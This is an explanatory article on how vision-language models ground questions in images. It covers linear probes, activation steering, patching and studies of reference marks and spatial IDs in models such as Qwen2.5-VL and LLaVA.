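# Linear probes and activation steering for visual grounding in vision-language models

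## How a vision-language model handles an image, and how probes and steering work

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and produces text. For example, given a photo of a desk and the question "What colour is the cup on the left?", it might answer "red". The big commercial chatbots can all do this, but research on how VLMs work internally mostly uses models whose weights anyone can download, such as LLaVA, Qwen3-VL and InternVL, because researchers have to read, and sometimes change, the model's internal numbers while it runs.

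To answer the question about the cup correctly, the model has to connect the words "the cup on the left" with the right part of the picture. Researchers call this visual grounding, and they want to know where in the model it happens and what form it takes. They often use two fairly simple tools to study it. A linear probe is a small classifier fitted to the model's internal numbers to test whether they contain a piece of information, such as which cup the question is about. Steering means adding a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to those internal numbers and checking whether the answer changes. What researchers can learn from either tool depends on what the model stores at each point, so it helps to follow one image through the model first.

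### From pixels to an answer

Many of the studies use Qwen3-VL, a model family from Alibaba. Each model consists of a vision encoder, a language model and a small network that connects the two (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*).

The vision encoder divides the image into a grid of small square patches and turns each patch into a vector. It processes the patches together, so the vector for a piece of cup handle also depends on the rest of the cup. The connecting network, which many papers call the projector, then merges each 2×2 block of these vectors into one image token, a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The older LLaVA-1.5 doesn't merge the vectors, so each patch becomes one image token. Its input images are 336 pixels on each side and its patches are 14, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens.

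The image tokens then join the text in the language model's input. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes this step for the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, where the patch vectors go into the context like the vector of any other token. A picture adds a few hundred of these vectors, which don't correspond to words in the model's vocabulary.

Qwen3-VL uses a method called DeepStack, which adds features from three depths of the vision encoder to the image tokens inside the first three layers of the language model. A probe on one of those layers therefore reads the image tokens while visual information is still being added.

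The rest of the computation happens in the language model's layers. Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each, and it holds 4,096 numbers for every token (Gandikota and Bau, 2026, *Gaze Heads*). These numbers are the token's hidden state. In each layer, the attention heads bring in information from other tokens, a small network transforms the result, and the layer adds both outputs to the hidden state it received. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the final prompt token into a score for every word in its vocabulary and uses those scores to pick the next word.

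So the information the model has stored about the red cup, including its colour, must travel from the image tokens to the final token. It can go directly, or it can go first to the question tokens and then from them to the final token.

### A question can only change image tokens that come after it

An attention head computes a score for every pair of tokens and turns each token's scores into weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much information the token receives from each of the others. Language models also apply a causal mask, which *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) defines as adding 0 to the score of every permitted token and −∞ to the score of every later one. A score of −∞ becomes a weight of zero, so each token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens.

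In most current VLMs the image precedes the question, as *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out, so the image tokens cannot receive information from the question at any layer. Their hidden states are the same whatever you ask about the desk. A probe on those states may well detect the red cup, the blue cup and their positions, but it can't detect which cup the question is about, because the states don't contain that information. The vision encoder can't add it, since it doesn't receive the question either.

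Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, measured the effect in Qwen3-VL. They compared the image tokens' hidden states under a full prompt with those produced by the image alone, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. With the question after the image, the average similarity was 0.91, and the difference from 1 was due to the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the image. With the question before the image, the average fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 in the patches whose states changed most. Image tokens that follow the question carry information about it. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, could tell from an object's image tokens whether the question referred to that object, but only when the question came before the image.

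Vision-language models mostly give worse answers when the question comes before the image. On NaturalBench, a test built from groups of paired questions and images, Abhinandan and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B got 27.0% of groups fully right with the question first and 35.1% with the question last. With the question first, LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" every time. Of the five models, only Gemma-3-27B showed no real difference. The researchers attribute the worse results to the final token hardly attending to a question that sits hundreds of image tokens back. This matters for probe studies because a question can leave a marker on the image tokens only when it comes first, and most of these models work less well that way.

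### Three things people mean by "the region the model attends to"

Suppose a user gives a model a photo with a red cup on the left, a blue cup on the right and a bare wall behind them, and asks for the colour of the left cup. The model answers "blue", and a heat map of its attention has a bright spot on the wall in the top-left corner. Which region did the model attend to?

The bright spot is the *attention location*: the image tokens on which the attention weights fall. To draw it, a researcher takes the weights from one text token to all the image tokens, usually averages them over heads, and lays them out on the patch grid. The red cup is the *referent*, the object that the question's words pick out. It is a fact about the question and the photo, and an annotator can draw a box around it without running any model. The blue cup is the *described region*, the part of the image whose content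 the answer reports. (Strictly, "blue" could also come from a model that found the right cup and got its colour wrong, which is why careful studies use images where each object would lead to its own recognisable answer.)

Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bits, Not Boxes*, averaged the attention of Qwen3-VL-8B over heads and layers for questions about objects in COCO, a standard collection of annotated photographs. The average peaked at the top-left image token for 89% of the questions. The peak fell on the object in question 9.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for a randomly chosen token. The cause is attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a lot of attention whatever the prompt is. Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, found that attention leaned toward the image border in all four VLMs they checked, whereas the boxes that people draw around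 relevant objects cluster toward the centre.

Attention does contain location information, but it takes some work to extract. Fu and colleagues compared each model's attention when given the question with its attention when given a generic request to describe the image, then gave more weight to the layers where the two fell in different places. The peak landed on the right object for 72% of COCO questions across their models, compared with 22% for plain averaging. The task seems to matter too. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) shows example images from tasks where the model has to output a box around a named object, and in these even the plain average falls on that object. Masking 20 particular heads makes that attention disappear, and the model then puts the box in the wrong place.

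Correct answers may be associated with where a model's attention falls but not with how sharply it is focused. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, scored how fragmented the attention map was on 3,090 examples from three smaller VLMs and found no correlation with correctness (0.001). *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) measured how much of the attention between image patches ran through the regions relevant to the question, and found 13.1% for correct answers and 4.2% for wrong ones. The two results are compatible because the fragmentation score ignores location, so a single sharp peak on an irrelevant corner of the image counts as perfectly focused, while the second measure checks attention against the referent.

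Mann and colleagues also masked the 30% of patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma, so these patches matter even though the shape of the attention map does not predict success.

Training can also make a model's attention match the regions it describes mainly by changing the descriptions. Berger and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with a reward for attending to the regions that its written reasoning mentions. The reward rose largely because the responses became shorter, falling from an average length of 230 to about 150, and referred to larger regions. When the researchers held the text fixed, the two attention heads used to compute the reward put no more attention on the mentioned regions than before, although the average over all heads in that layer rose slightly.

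The attention of some heads controls which region the model describes. Gandikota and Bau found about 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that attend to whichever panel of a comic strip the model is describing, and forcing their attention onto another panel usually makes the model describe that panel instead. But *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) finds that these heads handle only the step where the model reads out the region's content. Other heads link the question to an object in an earlier step, and a search for heads that attend to the described region mostly misses them.

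### The formula for a probe

This is a good reason to look at hidden states as well as attention weights. The standard tool for studying hidden states is the linear probe. It goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which studied image classifiers and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network.

The procedure is short. Run the model on labelled examples without training it any further. Save the hidden state h at one layer and one token. Then fit a classifier that predicts the label from h. With two classes, say "left" and "right", the usual choice is logistic regression:

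score = w·h + b

probability of "right" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here w is a vector with as many entries as h, b is a single number, and w·h is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. Fitting the probe means choosing the w and b that make the known labels most probable. A positive score means "right" and a negative one means "left".

Suppose a toy model's hidden states have two numbers instead of 4,096, and a probe has w = (1, 0) and b = −1. The state (0.4, 1) scores 1 × 0.4 + 0 × 1 − 1 = −0.6, so the probe predicts "left" and gives "right" a probability of about 35%. Adding 1·w changes the state to (1.4, 1) and raises the score to 0.4, so the probe predicts "right" with a probability of about 60%.

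That flip was guaranteed, because adding α·w to any state always raises the probe's score by α times the squared length of w. This follows from arithmetic alone, so the example shows only that the probe's output changed. Finding out whether the model would now answer "right" requires running the rest of the model.

The number of labelled examples also matters, because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit a few dozen of them perfectly by chance.

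### Difference of means, and steering

The other common way to get a direction involves no fitting at all. Average the hidden states under one condition, average them under the other, and subtract:

v = mean(h when "right") − mean(h when "left")

Steering then adds this direction to the hidden state at a chosen layer and token while the model runs, with a strength α:

h ← h + αv

The model then produces its answer from the changed state. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, did this in text-only models with a single pair of prompts. They subtracted the hidden states for "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the difference by a coefficient α and added the result back in, and the model's text became affectionate. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the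 difference over hundreds of prompt pairs, which removes much of the noise from any single pair. They also found that the text got worse when α was too high.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that steering with a fixed vector does not adjust for how much of the property is already present. A state that strongly encodes "right" gets the same shift as one that strongly encodes "left".

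Steering a VLM also involves choosing which tokens to modify. Researchers can add the steering vector to the image tokens of a single object, to all the image tokens, or to the last prompt token before the answer. Each choice tests a different idea about where the model stores the information.

A probe's w and a difference-of-means v often point in different directions, so adding them to a state can have different effects. In the toy model, suppose two "left" images give the states (0.4, 1) and (0.6, 1), and two "right" images give (1.4, 2) and (1.6, 2). The probe from before, with w = (1, 0), sorts all four correctly using only the first number. The group averages are (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 2), so v = (1, 1). Adding v to (0.4, 1) gives (1.4, 2), which is the state of one of the "right" images. Adding w instead gives (1.4, 1), which no image in the set produces. If the model's later layers use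 only the second number, adding w changes the probe's output but not the model's answer, while adding v changes both.

### Decodable information may go unused

A property is decodable if a probe can read it from the hidden states, and causally used if changing it changes the answer. In the toy example above, the probe read the first number perfectly even though the model didn't use it to produce its answer.

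Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the problem to the design of the experiment. Researchers train the probe on the states of an already trained model, and this step doesn't involve the model's output. A hidden state can hold what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information, which an earlier layer needed but no later layer uses. It can also hold information that nobody trained it to hold. When Alain and Bengio put probes on a small digit-recognition network before any training, its random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

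*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example of the widest possible gap between what a probe can decode and what the model's answers show. The correct label Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2, so the scores are (0, −2) when the label is 0 and (0, −1) when it is 1. Answer 0 always has the higher score, so the model always picks it and is right half the time. A probe on the second score would be 100% accurate, because that score is different for each label.

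To test whether a model uses the information in its hidden states, you have to intervene in its computation, for example by patching. Suppose two photos of the same size show a red cup and a blue cup, with the red cup on the left in the first photo and the cups swapped in the second. When asked for the colour of the left cup, the model should answer "red" for the first photo and "blue" for the second. The experimenter saves the hidden states from the first run, then repeats the second run, replacing the states of some chosen tokens at one layer with the saved ones. If the answer switches from "blue" to "red", those tokens at that layer carried something the model uses. Repeating this over layers and tokens maps where the information is at each stage. However, patching replaces everything a token holds, so it doesn't identify which direction within the hidden state changed the answer.

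Blocking attention is a closely related method, and a null result from it is easy to misread. Abhinandan and colleagues blocked the final token of Qwen3-VL-8B from attending to the image at every layer. When the question came after the image, accuracy did not change. Blocking the final token's attention to the question instead lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. Presumably, the question tokens had already taken in information from the image, and the final token got what it needed from them through the two-hop route described earlier. The unchanged accuracy therefore does not show that the model ignores the image.

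Causal tests can also check whether a model relies on the part of the image that shows the object in question. *Where To Look?* (2026) estimates how much each image token contributes to the output, then correlates that contribution with how much the token's patch overlaps the box around the object. A high correlation means that the model tends to rely more on tokens whose patches overlap the box.

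Steering tests a single direction, and it needs its own control because any large enough push will sometimes change a model's answer. Careful studies therefore also steer with a random vector of the same length. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any given direction (the typical cosine is about 1/64), so it disturbs the model by the same amount but points very little along v. If v flips 80% of the answers and random vectors flip 5%, v's direction matters, whereas a random flip rate of 70% would mean that the effect comes mostly from the size of the push. Song and colleagues ran this comparison and found that random vectors did consistently worse than the real ones.

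Passing the control shows only that the model *can* respond to v. A strong intervention might work through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own. The evidence is more convincing when subtracting v from the correct object's representation also turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

### An early example: *Line of Sight*

*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) applies probes, steering and a deletion test to one VLM, LLaVA-Next 7B. The results show how these methods can disagree.

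For the probe, they averaged the hidden states of all the image tokens at one layer and trained a linear classifier to sort images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. Probes at layers throughout the language model did about as well as classifiers on top of dedicated vision networks.

For steering, the researchers picked 50 random pairs of classes, took the difference of means for each pair, and added it to every image token while the model answered questions about a photo. A second AI model graded whether the answers matched the target class and were still coherent, and human raters largely agreed with its grades. The edits worked. When the researchers steered a photo of hay bales on a farm toward "pizza", the model kept the outdoor setting but described a picnic.

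Steering worked best in the early-to-middle layers and faded after that. To find out why, the researchers set the hidden states of all image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. Doing this in early layers made the descriptions incoherent, but after layer 12 it had a negligible effect. This suggests that by then the model has already moved the information it needs into the text tokens, which is consistent with the fading of the steering effect. However, the researchers checked only whether the descriptions were coherent, so they could have missed descriptions that were fluent but less accurate. The probes could still read the class from the image tokens in later layers, so those layers seem to hold class information that the model hardly uses.

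They also tried directions from text, such as the difference between the model's output vectors for two class names. These steered the model's representation of image content no better than random vectors did.

All of this concerns what a whole image shows. Averaging over the image tokens discards objects' locations, and an ImageNet photo normally has one main subject, so the experiment could not show whether the model tracks which of several objects a question is about.

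## Marking the object that a question refers to

Image tokens can become more useful when they take in information from text that precedes them. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) put a sentence before street photos in the input to LLaVA-OneVision 7B and used the image tokens to divide each photo into labelled regions. For photos of highways at night, naming that setting in the sentence raised the score from 63.4 to 68.2, while naming the wrong setting lowered it to 62.1. When the task was to outline the object that a phrase described, putting a caption first added only half a point. These scores don't show what form the information takes in the image tokens.

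Song and colleagues tested one form this marking could take. If a question is about a red cup, the model might add a mark to the cup's image tokens that means roughly "this is the object in question". It might add the same mark to the tokens of a dog or a triangle if the question were about that instead. They call this mark a reference representation. They used probes to look for it in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, then used steering to try to move it from one object to another.

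### Probing for the referent

Most of the images showed three coloured shapes, drawn from six colours and six shapes, with no colour or shape repeated within an image. The researchers aligned each shape with a 4 × 4 block of image tokens, so they knew which 16 tokens belonged to it.

The experiments used three tasks. A counting question asks how many shapes have some attribute ("How many shapes are red in the image?"), and a yes/no question asks whether any shape has it ("Is there a circle shape in the image?"). In both tasks, every shape with the attribute is a referent. A spatial question describes an object by its position relative to a landmark ("What shapes are above the green square?"). Exactly one shape fits the description, and it is the referent. The shape that is neither the referent nor the landmark is the non-referent.

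The researchers joined the hidden states of each object's 16 tokens into one vector and trained linear probes to classify the object as "referent" or "non-referent". They fitted a separate probe for each layer and task, each on 1,000 images with the two classes balanced. On all three tasks, accuracy was close to chance (50%) in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers. This is what you would expect if the model needs several layers to identify the object that the question refers to.

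However, these probes have enough inputs to fit 1,000 labels by chance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B represents each token with 3,584 numbers at each layer, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), so a probe that reads 16 tokens has 57,344 inputs.

Song and colleagues therefore ran three controls. They kept the images and labels but replaced the question with an empty string, a caption listing all three objects, or a caption listing three objects that weren't in the image. New probes fitted to these controls stayed at 50% in every layer. They had as many weights as the original probes, so probe size can't explain the original result. The original probes also couldn't have recognised referents from the image alone, for example because referents tended to be on the left.

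The researchers also take the controls as evidence that merely mentioning an object doesn't produce the mark. I̶t̶ The controls can't establish this.

A caption that lists all three objects doesn't indicate which one is labeled as the referent, so no probe could beat 50% with it, regardless of how mentioning an object affects the image tokens. A better comparison would be a text that mentions only one of the objects without asking about it, such as "An image with a red shape." Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the counting and yes/no probes are just detecting that an object matches a word in the text. The spatial task is stronger evidence because its question names neither of the two objects the probe has to distinguish.

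The model has to do some computation even to match an object to the question. The image tokens could hold the object's colour and the colour named in the question separately. But a linear probe only adds up the evidence from each, so it is badly suited to checking whether the two agree.

### Building the steering vector

For steering, Song and colleagues didn't use the probes' weights. They used differences between two runs on the same image. Suppose an image shows a red heart to the left of a blue square and a green triangle to the right of it. For the spatial task, the procedure is:

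1. Run the model with the question "What object is left of the blue square?" and save the hidden states of the heart and the triangle. The heart is the referent.
2. Run it on the same image with "right" instead of "left". Now the triangle is the referent.
3. For each object, take its hidden states from the run where it was the referent and subtract those from the run where it wasn't.
4. Average these differences over many images and scale the result to length 1. This gives one steering vector v per layer.

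The heart has the same pixels in both runs, so the subtraction removes most of the information about its colour, shape and position from its hidden states. Averaging over many objects removes most of the rest.

The counting and yes/no pairs are less well controlled. In a typical pair, the first question is about a colour that is in the image and the second is about one that isn't, so the second question has no referent. The resulting vector could therefore mix "the question is about this object" with "this object matches a word in the question".

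The researchers also included pairs such as "How many circle shapes?" and "How many not circle shapes?" Both questions mention circles, so a simple word match should mostly cancel out. These pairs worked for Qwen2.5-VL but made steering worse in InternVL3, so the researchers dropped them for that model's counting and yes/no vectors. InternVL3's mark may depend partly on matching words, or the model may handle "not" badly.

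### Moving the mark to another object

The researchers steered the model by adding αv to the image tokens of one object, subtracting it from those of another, or doing both, depending on the task.

| Task | Change to the image tokens | Intended change in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Subtract v from the only green shape | "1" becomes "0" |
| Counting | Add v to a shape that isn't green | "1" becomes "2" |
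| Yes/no | Subtract v from the only circle | "Yes" becomes "no" |
| Yes/no | Add v to a shape in an image without circles | "No" becomes "yes" |
| Spatial | Subtract v from the referent and add it to the other object | The model names the other object |

They made the change in 15 consecutive layers, using each layer's own vector. Each addition carried over to the next layer, so the total change built up across the block. The block covers more than half of the layers in Qwen2.5-VL's language model, so a successful edit is weak evidence about which layer matters. The researchers tried several blocks and strengths on a validation set, kept the best combination, and measured success on separate test examples. This avoids tuning on the test set, but the success rates still describe the best settings rather than typical ones.

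In Qwen2.5-VL, the edits changed the answer as intended in about 60% of counting examples and nearly all yes/no and spatial examples. In one counting example, the researchers added v to a blue cross, and the model then reported two green shapes instead of one. The model probably counted the cross because its tokens now carried the mark. The edit shouldn't have made the cross look greener, because v is an average over objects of many colours.

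Random vectors of the same length did worse on every task, but at high strengths they sometimes turned "1" into "0" or "yes" into "no", presumably because damaging an object's hidden states is enough to make the model miss it. Song and colleagues therefore found the strength at which random vectors began to succeed and allowed only lower strengths for the real vectors. The edits that make the model count an extra object, or report a circle that isn't there, are also harder to explain as damage. The spatial edit always adds and subtracts at the same time, so we can't tell from its high success rate whether either half would have been enough on its own.

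In all of these tests, the researchers steered only on examples that Qwen2.5-VL had answered correctly without steering. It got 94% of counting questions, 89% of yes/no questions and 99% of spatial questions right. The results therefore show that moving the mark can make a right answer wrong, but not that wrong answers come from a misplaced mark or that moving it to the correct object would fix them. The yes/no questions that the model got wrong would be a good place to test this.

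### Other tasks, photographs and a second model

If the mark is as general as the researchers suggest, a vector built from one task should work on another, and it usually did. For example, vectors from the counting task steered yes/no answers. Vectors typically worked best on the task they were built from. The exception to the general pattern of transfer was that spatial vectors did not work well on counting.

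There are at least two possible reasons for this. Each spatial pair has exactly one referent in both runs, so the difference contains no information about how many objects are relevant, which counting questions depend on. The counting vector might also contain the word-match signal that the spatial vector lacks. Song and colleagues note that the lower success on counting suggests the task doesn't rely entirely on the reference signal.

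The vectors also worked on photographs, although the researchers had built them only from coloured shapes. They selected 100 images from COCO and used the dataset's object outlines to find which image tokens to change. When they asked the model which objects were to the left of a bottle, subtracting the mark from the correct object and adding it to another made the model answer "wine glass". They counted a spatial edit as successful only if the answer named the new object and left out the old one. Vectors from other tasks worked less well on the photographs than vectors from the same task, but still far better than random ones.

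However, the photographs were easier than ordinary ones. Each had at most four objects, all of different kinds, with three of them clearly separated from left to right, and the researchers removed cluttered or ambiguous scenes by hand. This excluded scenes such as a desk with two cups, where the model has to work out which cup the user means. The coloured shapes have the same limitation, since no colour or shape repeats. These tests leave open whether the mark can separate two objects of the same kind in a busy scene.

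InternVL3 gave broadly similar results for both probing and steering, but it is related to Qwen2.5-VL. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *InternVL3* that the 8B version started from the language model Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen2.5-VL's language model also comes from the Qwen2.5 family. Because the two models have different vision encoders, the replication makes it less likely that the mark is a quirk of one encoder, but it could still be a feature of this family of language models.

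### Questions also strengthen the attributes they ask about

For their second finding, on colour and shape, Song and colleagues built a vector for each attribute. They used an approach from *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), where steering with such vectors made a model perceive a red flower as blue. The vector for "red" is the average hidden state of red objects minus the average over all objects, computed from 1,000 images with no text before them. The dot product of an object's hidden states with this vector measures how strongly they represent red.

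The prompt "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" strengthened the shape signal much more than the colour signal, and the matching prompt about colour did the reverse. A question can also strengthen attributes it doesn't name. When the researchers asked which object was to the left of a blue square, the signals for the colour and shape of the object on the left grew in the late layers, while signals for colours and shapes that weren't in the image changed little. The researchers call this attribute modulation.

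The referent's colour and shape signals grew several layers after the probes could first identify it. The researchers suggest that the model first picks out the object and then sharpens its attributes. The timing is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove that the first step causes the second. A direct test would be to add the mark to another object and measure whether that object's colour and shape signals then grow.

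To see whether the late changes affect the answer, Song and colleagues froze the hidden states of the referent's image tokens from a chosen layer onward, so later layers could read them but not update them. They compared the model's score for the referent's colour with its score for the other object's colour. The gap between the scores narrowed whichever layer the freezing started from, even in the final layers, and the results for shape were similar. The model became less confident in the right answer, which is a weaker effect than changing the answer. Because freezing blocks every update to those tokens, it can't isolate the effect of attribute modulation.

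In a second experiment, the researchers directly added or subtracted the colour and shape vectors at either the referent's tokens or the other object's. Changes at the referent's tokens moved the model's confidence over a much wider range than changes at the other object's, especially in late layers. In those layers, the model seems to get the attributes mainly from the object that the question is about.

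### The question has to come first

The reference mark can appear on image tokens only when the prompt states the task before showing the image, as some AI agents' prompts do. The usual prompt shows the image first, so the model has to keep track of the relevant object on its text tokens.

When the question comes before the image, it may affect the answer mainly through the image tokens. Abhinandan and colleagues blocked the final token of Qwen3-VL-8B from attending directly to a question in that position, and accuracy didn't fall. Blocking its attention to the image instead lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points. Without direct attention, information about the question can still reach the final token through the tokens in between, most of which are image tokens. This would explain why changing the mark there has such a strong effect.

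Both models that Song and colleagues studied also do worse when the question comes before the image instead of after it. On NaturalBench, Abhinandan and colleagues found that this order lowered the share of groups answered entirely correctly from 27.7% to 10.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 35.5% to 27.6% for InternVL3-8B. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (Gupta and Gandelsman, 2026) reports a similar drop for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 62.1% to 45.3%, on MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions that require looking at the image. The coloured shapes are easy enough that the models do well even with the question first, so the steering results come from a setting where this weakness hardly shows.

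Gupta and Gandelsman also looked for the layers at which the question-first prompt goes wrong. In the related InternVL2-8B, they replaced the final token's hidden state with the one from an image-first run, where the question comes last. Replacing it before layer 17 rarely corrected wrong answers, but replacing it from about layers 18 to 20 onward corrected many. By that stage, therefore, the final token lacks something it would have had if the question came last. Marking the right object evidently doesn't always make up for this.

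Repeating the question after the image might allow a better test. Abhinandan and colleagues showed that the image tokens are then identical to those in a question-first prompt, so any reference mark would still be there. The final token would also have the question close by. In Qwen3-VL-8B, repeating the question brought NaturalBench performance back to the level of the image-first prompt. On Winoground, which tests whether a model can match similar captions to similar images, the model got 37.5% of groups right with the repeated question, compared with 31.8% with the image-first prompt. Subtracting the mark from the repeated-question prompt would show whether the model still relies on it when it can also read the question after the image.

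Another approach is to give the question to the vision network itself. *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* describes a vision transformer trained with language as an additional input. Its middle layers separate scenes that contain the entity in the question from scenes that don't, and a later stage grounds the object. A question can affect visual processing before the image reaches a language model, but only if the vision network is built to take language as input.

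## Object positions stored on the words that name them

Prompts usually put the image before the question, so a VLM can add information from the image to its representations of the question's words at every layer. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* that VLMs store objects' positions in these word representations.

On this account, a model asked "Is the cup to the left or right of the plate?" adds the cup's location to the hidden state of the word "cup" and the plate's location to that of "plate", and later layers use these to work out the answer. The researchers call the stored location a spatial ID and claim that it is a linear component, meaning that the model adds roughly the same vector to the word's state for any object in the same place.

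### Swapping hidden states with a mirrored photo

Kang and colleagues used a form of patching they call mirror swapping to find where the location is stored. They ran the model on photos from COCO-Spatial, a set of COCO photos with questions about the relative positions of two objects, and on the mirror image of each photo with the same question. Mirroring a photo swaps "left" and "right" in the correct answer. They then patched hidden states from the mirrored run into the original run, one layer at a time, in separate tests for the image tokens, all the text tokens, and only the words for the two objects. When a word was split into several tokens, such as "therm" and "ometer", they patched only the last one.

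They measured the effect as a fraction of what mirroring the whole photo does:

belief shift = (P_original − P_swapped) / (P_original − P_mirrored)

P is the probability of the answer that is correct for the original photo. If P is 0.9 for the original, 0.1 for the mirrored photo and 0.5 after the swap, the belief shift is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

Swapping the image tokens had a strong effect in early layers, but the effect faded and was gone after the middle of the model. Swapping all the text tokens had little effect in early layers and an increasing effect from the middle onward. Swapping just the object words had an effect only in a narrow band of middle layers.

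The first two results had to come out roughly this way, because swapping every image token before the first layer amounts to showing the model the mirrored photo, and swapping every text token after the last layer replaces the final token, which determines the answer. The result for object words was not guaranteed, so it is better evidence. The effect presumably begins once those words contain the objects' locations and ends once that information has moved to other tokens. On COCO photos, swapping the object words and their immediate neighbours also changed the answer more than swapping an equal number of other words.

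The control experiment is less useful. The researchers changed the photo's colours instead of mirroring it and got belief shifts from −20 to 20, which they take as a sign that mirror swapping isolates spatial information. But recolouring a photo hardly changes the answer to a left-right question, so the denominator is close to zero and the result varies widely whatever the swap does. The numerator alone would have been a better control.

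Kang and colleagues also tried questions about colour, using pairs of images with the same objects in the same places but in different colours. In one example, swapping the word "backpack" had no effect, as you would expect if it stores only a location. Swapping the colour words did change the answer, again in the middle layers, and over 100 images it had more effect than swapping other words. They suggest that each colour word stores the location where that colour appears, and that the model matches this location to the backpack's. The colour words might instead store which object has the colour. Trying to extract a location from the colour words would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

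### Extracting a spatial ID

To find the vector, the researchers needed many images of the same object in different places. They pasted pairs of rendered 3D objects onto random natural backgrounds, with each object in one cell of a 4 × 4 grid. They used 90 pairs, four object sizes and all 16 × 15 ways of putting two objects in different cells, for a total of 90 × 4 × 16 × 15 = 86,400 images.

Write φ(o, c, r) for the hidden state of the word for object o, at some layer, when the object is in column c and row r. The derivation has three steps:

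1. Average the word's state over the 16 cells: φ̄(o) = (1/16) Σ φ(o, c, r).
2. Subtract this average from the state for each cell: Δ_o(c, r) = φ(o, c, r) − φ̄(o). This removes what the word's state has in common across all placements, including its meaning.
3. Average over all N objects: Δ(c, r) = (1/N) Σ Δ_o(c, r). This is the spatial ID for that cell.

As a toy example, suppose there are two cells, left and right, and each word's state is two numbers. The state of "cup" is (5, 1) when the cup is on the left and (5, 3) when it is on the right, while the state of "dog" is (2, 4) on the left and (2, 6) on the right. The averages are (5, 2) for "cup" and (2, 5) for "dog". Subtracting each word's average from its states leaves (0, −1) for the left cell and (0, 1) for the right cell with both words. These differences of means are the spatial IDs.

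The horizontal axis h is the average of Δ(right cell) − Δ(left cell) over every pair of cells in the same row, which makes 24 pairs. For each row, the differences add up to

3Δ(4, r) + Δ(3, r) − Δ(2, r) − 3Δ(1, r)

so the outer columns count three times as much as the inner ones. A straight line fitted to the four columns by least squares would have the same direction. The vertical axis v comes from pairs of cells in the same column.

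Kang and colleagues extracted spatial IDs from 11 VLMs. The 16 IDs form a rough 4 × 4 grid when plotted along the two axes at the layers where image information reaches the words, and the state of the word "left" lies closer to the leftmost IDs. Fewer than ten object pairs were enough for the two axes to account for about half of the variation among the IDs, which means a good part of it can lie outside a flat, regular grid.

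The prompt "Is there an x or y in the image?" gave similar IDs, so the models seem to store locations on object words even when the question isn't about location. In some models, the horizontal and vertical axes were strongly correlated, so an edit meant to move an object sideways could also move it up or down. In LLaVA, however, a direct test found that horizontal steering didn't change answers about "above" and "below", nor did vertical steering change answers about "left" and "right".

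### How attention could produce spatial IDs

The researchers give a short argument for why such a vector might appear in many different models. Suppose the image token at position p is roughly a sum of two parts:

x_p = s_p + Pψ(p)

Here s_p describes what the patch shows, ψ(p) is a code for its position, and the matrix P converts that code into the model's vector space. Now suppose that an attention head at the word "cup" puts nearly all its weight on the token p* that shows the cup. The head multiplies that token by a fixed matrix W and adds the result to the word's state:

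h_cup ← h_cup + W·s_cup + WP·ψ(p*)

Averaging over all placements of the cup changes only the last term, where the average position code ψ̄ replaces ψ(p*). Subtracting the average therefore leaves

Δ(p*) ≈ WP·(ψ(p*) − ψ̄)

The cup's appearance has cancelled out, so a dog in the same place would give the same vector. If this vector points more toward the output direction for "left" than the one for "right", the model is more likely to answer "left".

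The argument requires attention to land on the right object, and Kang and colleagues say it almost always does in practice. That claim is too strong for attention averaged over heads, which often peaks on an irrelevant corner of the image, but the argument only requires that some heads attend to the object. The argument also assumes that the cup's appearance vector is the same wherever the cup is, although the vision encoder mixes each patch with its surroundings.

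To check the argument, the researchers fitted a linear map of rank 3 (one that uses only three independent directions) from the position codes to the spatial IDs. The map accounted for 85% of the variation in the IDs in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 87% in Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and 90% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, measured on the same IDs used to fit it. Position codes can also fit many other quantities that change smoothly across an image, so these results are consistent with the argument but don't show that the IDs come from those codes.

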